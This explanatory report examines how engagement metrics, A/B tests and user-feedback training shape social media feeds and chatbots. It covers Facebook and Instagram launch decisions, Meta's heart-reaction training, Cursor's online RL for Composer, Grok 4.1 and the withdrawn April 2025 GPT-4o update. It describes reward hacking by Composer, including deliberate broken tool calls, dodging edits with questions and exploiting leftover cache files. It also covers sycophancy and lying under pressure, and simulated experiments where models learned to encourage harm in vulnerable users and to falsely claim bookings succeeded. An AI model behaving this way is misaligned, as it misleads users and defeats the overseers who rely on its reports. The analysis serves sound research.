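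The survey can't measure the effect of changing almost everybody's Facebook feed at once. If publishers noticed that angry posts did better and wrote more of them, people in the holdout group would have seen those posts too. Both groups would then have been worse off, but the difference between them would still have been close to zero.

Employees tested several fixes. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook predicted whether users would say a political post was worth their time and used the prediction in ranking. This reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Another proposal was to stop boosting posts that were likely to travel through long chains of reshares. According to an internal memo from April 2020 that The Wall Street Journal obtained, Zuckerberg was willing to test this but not to launch it if it materially reduced MSI, the metric Facebook had introduced to encourage better social contact.

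In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts, which shows its managers could accept less engagement in at least one area. Two other platforms at the workshop also used different rules for political and health content.

The company disputes the general picture. Its spokesman Andy Stone said its ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions. Fortune (2021) reports that Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, told the Associated Press that "we do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety". Leaked documents probably overrepresent complaints, since employees have less reason to write memos about changes that went well. But Bickert's general denial doesn't address the April 2020 decision.

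### Do people want what they engage with?

Outsiders could test Twitter's engagement ranking without leaked documents, because users could switch to a timeline of the newest posts from accounts they followed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant, and the team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which list a tweet came from.

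The team had registered its main hypotheses in advance. These are some of the differences between the two lists, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
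| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so reviewers who judged the launch by time spent would have approved it. Reviewers who asked people whether they wanted to see the tweets it selected would probably have approved it too, because the average answer was slightly positive. They would have had to look at political tweets separately to find that people liked the ranking's choices less.

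Milli and colleagues built a third list from the tweets people said they wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan content, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Choosing tweets by what people say they want therefore has the side effect of showing them less from the other side, at least when there are only about twenty tweets to choose from. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the study looked at what they saw at one point in time, so it can't show lasting changes in opinions.

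Simplifying a feed's ranking can expose users to more untrustworthy sources. When Facebook gave users a mostly chronological feed in a 2020 experiment, they spent 20% less time on it over three months, and the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. Facebook's normal ranking used quality scores as well as predicted engagement, and the chronological feed lost some of the protection those scores provided against such sources.

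### Results that reverse after a few months

Most launch tests are short, which favours changes whose benefits appear before their drawbacks. Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases in which the first result was misleading. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a more recent paper on what companies have learned about long tests, adds an experiment with Facebook's notifications.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
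|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality scores from ranking for a test group | Views up by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |
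| YouTube ranks by watch time as well as clicks | Clicks fall | More people keep using the site |

A two-week test with time spent or views as its OEC would have led the platforms to the wrong decision in the first three of these cases. They would have kept the extra notifications, removed the quality scores and kept the trashy videos.

The slow response is typical. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test shows just over a quarter of it. The early effect can also have the wrong sign, as the table shows. But participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the long term* didn't agree on how often novelty effects would change a decision.

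Platforms can sometimes avoid trading engagement for fewer notifications. Meta (2022) describes an older Instagram model that sent notifications to people who were likely to click them, including many who would have opened the app anyway. A newer model estimates whether a notification makes someone use Instagram who otherwise wouldn't have. Sending only notifications with a large estimated effect substantially reduced their number with no fall in engagement.

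Longer tests solve the problem when a metric captures only short-term effects, but they don't help as much if the long-term metric is also wrong. Microsoft adopted sessions per user for Bing to protect users, because satisfied people return to a search engine. But people also return to an app out of habit, even when they would rather not. According to a court filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Zuckerberg was warned on social media addiction, filing says* (2023), a Meta employee wrote in 2021 that nobody wakes up wanting to open Instagram as many times as possible that day, but that product teams were trying to achieve this. The number of times a person opens Instagram is nearly the same metric as Bing's sessions per user.

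Platforms could measure well-being directly, but it is a poor launch metric because ranking changes typically move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations would take about 160,000 survey responses per group for each launch. Facebook's own staff described measures of users' sentiment as often too noisy to guide everyday decisions. When a change improves well-being but reduces engagement, managers who insist on statistically clear evidence will therefore usually see only the drop in engagement.

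### A launch decision in court

The 2026 trials against Meta have produced a detailed account of one such decision. Instagram's "Take a Break" tool suggests a ten-minute pause after someone has scrolled for a certain time. At first, users had to turn it on. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified in Oakland in August that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had turned it on and then taken the break. A later review found 0.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Meta Staffer Says 99% Of Teens Shunned Early Safety Tool*.

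His team wanted the tool to be on by default for younger teenagers, but managers refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he told the jury, according to AP's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*. Those metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports that he said there was a lot of fear of large declines, which several levels of managers would have had to explain to their superiors. Managers can therefore reject a change because they expect it to lower a metric, before anyone has tested it.

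Turning Take a Break on by default would have made a big difference to how many people used it. In an internal Meta study of another feature, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. In 2021, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri wrote publicly that more than 90% of teenagers who set Take a Break reminders kept them on. That could be true even if few teenagers used the feature, because his figure left out the vast majority who never set a reminder.

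Meta has since introduced accounts for teenagers with the tool on by default, and said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept their default restrictions. Meta denies the states' allegations. Mosseri objected in court to the focus on a single feature, and Volichenko agreed under cross-examination that not every teenager would find the tool useful. Volichenko's account suggests that Meta rejected the default because it expected usage to fall, though it would have been reasonable to reject a default that annoyed most users for little benefit.

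Employees' incentives may explain why having people in the process made so little difference. According to AP, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and now one of the company's best-known critics, testified that performance reviews and pay for people working on its products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent. A manager who approves a change that lowers those figures risks a worse review and lower pay, and hardly anyone can prove that the change helped users.

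The reviewers may also have lacked information. In 2018, employees proposed an audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, but worried that an outside expert might recommend changes the product teams wouldn't accept, according to Duffy (2026), in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*. Meta never carried out the audit, though it says other research led to new safety settings. In another case, in-house lawyers removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before Mosseri saw it. He told the court he hadn't known about the removal, according to Atkins (2026), in *'News To Me'*.

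Much of this evidence is testimony from former employees who left unhappy, in lawsuits where lawyers opposing the company chose the documents. It also concerns only one company, and far less has come out about launch decisions elsewhere. For example, the passages about TikTok's owner in the 2023 filing cover dangerous viral challenges, not how it chose between versions of its app.

### Feeds and chatbots

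The launch process for a chatbot looks similar to that of a social media platform. OpenAI runs A/B tests on ChatGPT and tracks retention among other metrics, and people make the final decision. Some of the people are also the same, including Fidji Simo, who used to run the Facebook app and joined OpenAI in 2025 to lead its consumer business. The temptation to trust a short test therefore carries over fairly directly. An incomplete chatbot answer leads to a follow-up question, just as a bad search page led to a second query, and a developer who counts messages or queries per user would record both as success.

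A model update, however, immediately changes the words users read, while a ranking change reorders posts that other people wrote. A ranking change can encourage those people to write angrier posts, but that takes time, and users can still see who wrote each post. A model's output may have no other author whose reputation a reader could check. A new version that is more inclined to agree with people may agree with a programmer about a faulty design and with a patient about stopping a medicine.

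Fixes to a language model are also harder to confine to one subject than fixes to a feed. Facebook could remove the weight on predicted comments for political posts and leave the rest of the feed alone. A language model uses the same parameters for every subject, so a correction for medical questions may alter its behaviour on other subjects. Developers can add instructions or filters for particular topics, but these don't undo what the model learned in training.

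Another advantage of feeds is that thousands of people see the same post. Platforms can ask a sample of them about it, or check whether it gets approval from people who usually disagree with each other, which tends to indicate quality. Most chatbot answers have one reader, so a developer can't collect a thousand independent user reactions to the same answer, though it can have experts or another model grade a sample of conversations.

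A chatbot developer releases far fewer updates than a large platform launches features, so its managers have time to examine each update properly. It could also use a long holdout, as platforms do, and keep a small group of users on an older model for several months. This would cost more than a holdout for a feed because the old model needs its own processors. Some users would also resent missing the improvements. The holdout would reveal whether people gradually stop using a more flattering model, but not whether those who stay are getting worse advice.

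## Live tests of models trained and released on user feedback

Chatbot developers can use people's reactions both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. A few companies have published results from doing this with real users. Most of the results favor the company's own product, so the problems the companies admit are probably more informative.

### Longer conversations and returning users

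One early account comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that used best-of-n sampling, showing users whichever of four replies a small reward model scored highest. The labels for training the reward model cost nothing because they came from users' behavior. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking, or if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply.

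The team tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days. These are the changes compared with having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, while the one between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be chance. Chai usually measured conversation length for about twelve hours and ran the slower retention test only on systems that beat the previous best. Under that rule, Chai could have discarded the reward model in the second row before learning how well it retained users.

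The preprint is rough, with an "X" in place of some numbers. It also treats retention as the goal, so it can't show whether the people who came back were better off.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta ran a better-controlled experiment on its AI chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' reactions.

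Users of the chatbot can hold a finger on a message to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up clicks because hearts were more closely associated with users coming back. When the share of messages with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The figure was 5% for thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI used in training the ChatGPT update it withdrew. These are only correlations, and people who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to react positively to its messages and to come back.

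The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. The team then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a blend of three scores. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the heart score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Randomly chosen users then got one of the three models, and each model received at least a million prompts.

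| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts (%) | 11.4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Replies containing "bye" (%) | 0.72 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase adds only about 280 per million messages. The team's 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 19%. The team calculated it as if every prompt were independent, but one user can leave dozens of hearts. The real interval is therefore probably wider, and the smaller gain may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the larger gain.

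Han and colleagues write that the models maintained helpfulness and safety, which somewhat overstates the results. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on expert comparisons, so a drop of 0.25 means that experts would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. This is a moderate loss, but it matters because helpfulness is what most people want from an assistant.

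The model with the highest heart weight also began ending conversations for no reason, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because goodbyes are correlated with pleasant chats but don't make them pleasant.

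But the goodbyes account for little of the increase in hearts. If such messages get twice the usual number of hearts, raising their share by 2.1 percentage points adds only about 2% to the total. The team attributes most of the change to a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. That may be harder to deal with than the goodbyes, because the word "bye" is easy to count and it's not obvious how much cheerfulness is too much.

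The team saw no obvious exploitation of the reward in the model with a heart weight of 0.1, but it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both heart-trained models asked only about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts were still rising at the highest weight, unlike the gold scores in the over-optimisation experiments, which eventually fell. Someone watching only hearts would have had no reason to stop raising the weight, and the team found the problem by reading conversations.

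### The heart score as a gate

Han and colleagues also propose using the heart score to decide which models Meta releases. They took ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had compared in A/B tests, had the reward model score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the actual changes in heart reactions. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful. Meta could estimate a new version's effect on heart reactions before any user saw it, and block versions predicted to reduce them.

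However, nobody had trained those ten versions directly on the heart score, so the correlation shows how well the score works before it becomes a target. For the two models trained on it, the score rose by 18% and 33%, and hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, so the score still correctly predicted an increase. But hearts themselves were a flawed measure, and a gate using this score would have passed both models and ranked the one with the needless goodbyes first. The gate would also be a weak check on any model trained with the same reward model, because training has already raised the score.

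Han and colleagues address some of this by saying developers should use the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

With this condition, the outcome depends on how large a decline the other checks allow. A limit of 0.1 on the fall in helpfulness would have passed the model with a heart weight of 0.1 and blocked the one with a weight of 0.3, while a limit of 0.3 would have passed both. People have to set that limit, which means deciding how much helpfulness they would give up for more hearts.

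### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has made the release of new versions part of training. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

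0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only when p is above 25%, and a model trained this way learns to show nothing when p is lower. People chose the 25% threshold. The real reward is more complicated and also depends, for example, on the suggestion's size.

After each batch of reactions, the software updates the model in proportion to

reward × gradient of log p(suggestion)

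where p(suggestion) is now the probability that the model gave to the suggestion it made. The formula is only valid for suggestions from the current model. After an update, the old reactions are out of date, so Cursor has to give the new checkpoint to users before it can calculate the next update. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. This looks like a real improvement rather than the result of suggesting only the most obvious edits, unless the accepted suggestions became shorter or more trivial, which Jain's figures don't cover. Jain also doesn't mention any test that a checkpoint had to pass before it reached users.

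### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. It can read files, run commands and edit code throughout a project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company blog post from March 2026, describe a similar loop with a gate:

1. Programmers use the current checkpoint, and software turns their responses into rewards.
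2. The training software uses billions of tokens from these sessions to update the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The post doesn't state whether a person approves each checkpoint or software does so by applying fixed thresholds. If software does, the whole cycle, including release to customers, runs without human review.

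The gate is partly independent of the reward. One of the suites is CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from the work of the company's own engineers. A checkpoint that had only learned to please users would have no obvious advantage on these tasks. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and Cursor regularly replaces the tasks with harder ones.

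Small losses could still pass the gate and add up, as with guardrail metrics on social media. At this pace, 50 releases take just over ten days. Comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as the previous one would catch the accumulated loss.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the loop increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Response delay also fell by 10.3%, which may explain part of the improvement in satisfaction. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to Chai's chatbot, conversations became 3% shorter. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for the Composer test.

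### Broken commands and avoided edits

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer exploited its reward. One involved tool calls, which are commands Composer issues, such as "read this file". Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to produce an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept it from receiving a negative reward.

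As an invented example, suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so Composer would score better by making a broken call, which earns 0. The same arithmetic makes the Tab model show nothing when a suggestion is likely to fail, but Cursor wanted that result. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting broken calls as negative examples. The post doesn't say who or what noticed the problem.

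In the other, less obvious failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Sometimes a question is the right response, but the reward never made asking too many worse than editing. The editing rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward. Cursor says it caught the problem "through monitoring", and the post includes a graph of the share of responses with edits.

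The post doesn't credit the evaluation suites with finding either problem. People at Cursor seem to provide oversight partly by watching trends across many checkpoints. According to the technical report on Composer 2, staff similarly noticed during training on simulated tasks that the model was writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and they added rewards to correct such behavior.

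### Are users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues accept that a live system gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with there. Cheating on a simulated task just raises the model's score, but real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report.

Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then uses tricks that earn more reward in the simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives examples from artificial tasks. In some of these, software removes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it. Composer once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how the deleted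 function had been defined. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found both tricks with monitoring tools that use AI agents. When a customer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted code to recover, so training on real requests removes at least the first opportunity.

The two failures in the live loop show why this is not enough. Both happened without Composer misleading anyone. A programmer whose request ended in a broken command could presumably see that it had failed, but the software discarded the example, so the programmer's reaction never affected training. Jackson and colleagues write that raising the reward improves the model "by definition" if the reward truly captures what users want, but in both cases it didn't capture that.

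Users can also only judge what they notice. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough for a programmer to run the code and find an obvious bug, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice may never find out that the advice was bad. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for programming mistakes that show up quickly, but much weaker for conversation, where Meta's users gave more hearts to a model that experts would probably have found less helpful.

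### Grok 4.1's silent rollout

xAI used live comparisons to test a general chatbot before announcing it. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company gave preliminary versions to a growing share of its users from 1 to 14 November 2025. In blind comparisons on live traffic, people (presumably the users themselves) preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time. xAI had trained its style and personality with other AI models as judges, and doesn't say that it trained on the users' choices.

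xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the announcement, contains less flattering results. One test asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, to see whether the model goes along with it. Grok 4 did so 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. The rate of lying under pressure rose from 43% to 49% and 46%. The card's text says that training reduced both sycophancy and lying. That may be true in comparison with the same model without this training, but users got a model that was worse than Grok 4 on both.

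The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that xAI's push for emotional intelligence made the model too eager to please. This is plausible, but Grok 4.1 differs from the earlier model in many ways, and xAI published no experiment that isolates the cause. Still, a two-week preference test can favour a model about three times as sycophantic as an earlier one, and the higher sycophancy did not block the release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes lowering the reward during training when a language model judges a response to be harmful, for example because it is sycophantic. Training therefore penalised sycophancy, but only in forms the judge could recognise.

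### Manipulation aimed at a few users

None of these companies published a test of whether training on feedback harms particular kinds of user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for such harm in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because repeatedly training on real people's feedback would be expensive and, in such sensitive situations, ethically doubtful. They started with a Llama model with 8 billion weights that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the software trained the model on highly and poorly rated conversations, then used the updated model to produce new ones.

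| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
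| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. At first, all the simulated users rewarded them, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation. Short character descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A further check suggested that the effect did not depend on descriptions that called the users gullible.

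The remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations. In the booking experiment, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

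An average over users can easily hide this kind of harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of a chatbot's conversations are about such problems, that 2% of the people in them are open to manipulation, and that the model encourages something harmful in 80% of those people's conversations. The harm then occurs in one conversation in 6,250. The people affected give better ratings than before, so average satisfaction rises slightly and an A/B test favours the new model. A guardrail on complaints doesn't help either, because these users are pleased.

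Standard safety tests can also miss the problem because their questions don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. In the experiment with 2% of users, scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark were no different from those before training.

Reading conversations would help only if people choose the right ones. With the invented numbers, a person reading 1,000 random conversations would have about a 15% chance of seeing a harmful case, but would expect to find 16 in 1,000 conversations about these problems. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend inspecting suspicious answers from the conversations used in training.

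Their results show that training can produce a model that identifies and exploits such users if their feedback rewards it, but not how many real people would give such feedback. Meta's data suggest looking for them in role-playing, relationship support and companionship conversations. These had the largest increases in hearts when Han and colleagues split their A/B test by type of conversation, and they are where people who depend on a chatbot seem most likely to be.

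## The April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

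The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already ruled out flattering users or always agreeing with them, as Fortune reported that week. Besides flattering users, the withdrawn version showed sycophancy by confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. A sycophancy test that checks only whether a model accepts false statements could therefore miss a model that applauds a reckless decision.

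### From many candidates to one

OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately, then combines them into one updated model and evaluates the result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. The company kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave these to some users in an A/B test.

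A version called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of that team said HH felt off, because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI still released it.

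The dates below come mostly from OpenAI, and the version names from Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Chief executive Sam Altman receives puzzling emails from people who feel that ChatGPT understands them as nobody else has. Late in the month, OpenAI releases a version called GG. |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing HH. |
| Friday 25 April | Every user has HH. Altman announces that it has a better personality. |
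| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH. Late that night, it changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts putting GG back, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer account. |

Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG, the version OpenAI restored, among them. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, which may well be true compared with HH. But benchmark gains influenced the rollback as well as the launch, and OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August.

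### How a new reward can tip the balance

For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its weighted blend of rewards. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the clicks can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can do this even if nobody alters the primary one. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the click reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the clicks have weight w and the primary reward has the rest, then

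candid answer's lead = 0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.5 × w

When clicks have a weight of 10%, the candid answer scores 0.13 higher than the flattering one, so training makes candid answers more common. Above a weight of about 29%, the flattering answer scores higher and becomes more common instead.

A second change can lower that threshold. ChatGPT's memory, for example, lets it refer to earlier conversations, which could make its flattery more personal and so more popular. Suppose this raises the flattering answer's advantage in clicks from 0.5 to 0.9. The candid answer's lead is then:

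| Weight on clicks | Flattery's advantage in clicks: 0.5 | Flattery's advantage in clicks: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| 20% | +0.06 | −0.02 |

A team that tested only the higher weight, or only the memory feature, would find that training still favoured candid answers, but with both changes it favours flattery. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that changes that looked beneficial individually may have made the model more flattering when combined. Unlike in the earlier four-stage example, the damage here can happen in one round of selection.

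OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on another user signal before it added the clicks. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe this signal in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in the blog post *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Employees called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Some had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, the click reward added to an existing pressure, and even a modest weight on it might have been too much.

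### Which parts are certain

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more tentative than its description of the launch. The claims have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | OpenAI states it as fact |
| No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy | OpenAI states it as fact |
| The combined changes weakened the primary reward | OpenAI believes it |
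| Memory makes sycophancy worse | OpenAI has seen it in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect |
| Users were more likely to return daily to HH | Four unnamed employees |
| Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the launch | Three unnamed employees |

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gives the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that OpenAI teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model without the click reward, which would have shown how much that reward mattered.

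Accounts of the warning also conflict. OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. This is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy, though both could be true if the discussion there never became part of the formal review. The decision looks worse if the warning was about sycophancy, which OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged, than if it was a vague sense that something was off, which is easy to overrule.

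### Why the review did not stop it

The offline evaluations generally looked good because they did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Such a test would have been feasible, since Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (making things up), but used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

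The A/B test measured whether people liked HH and how they used it. Flattery can improve those figures for the same reason it is harmful, so a larger or longer test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice.

Yet complaints started as soon as everyone had HH. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. These complaints don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about average opinion. People who post about chatbots may be unusual, and people probably recognise flattery more easily in other people's screenshots than in compliments on their own ideas.

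Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong before the launch, and the people making the decision knew about their doubts. By OpenAI's account, the company considered holding back the update because of these subjective remarks, despite good evaluations and A/B results, but launched it because the users who tried it had reacted well. Metrics ranked the candidates, but people made the final decision and gave the metrics more weight than the testers' objections.

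OpenAI had some reason to release the update despite the objection, since a rule that any uneasy tester can block a release would stop many good updates. OpenAI's accounts don't give the number of earlier objections that had turned out to be unfounded, so outsiders can't judge how much weight this one deserved. But OpenAI ran vibe checks specifically to catch problems that evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so good results on those tests were a weak reason to dismiss the objection. Waiting a week to find out what felt off would have done little harm, since OpenAI itself expected the update to be fairly subtle.

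### Why users approve of flattery

Researchers had already shown that approval is a poor guide to accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. In human comparisons of the kind used to train reward models, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. The assistants in the study are long obsolete, but people probably still have these preferences.

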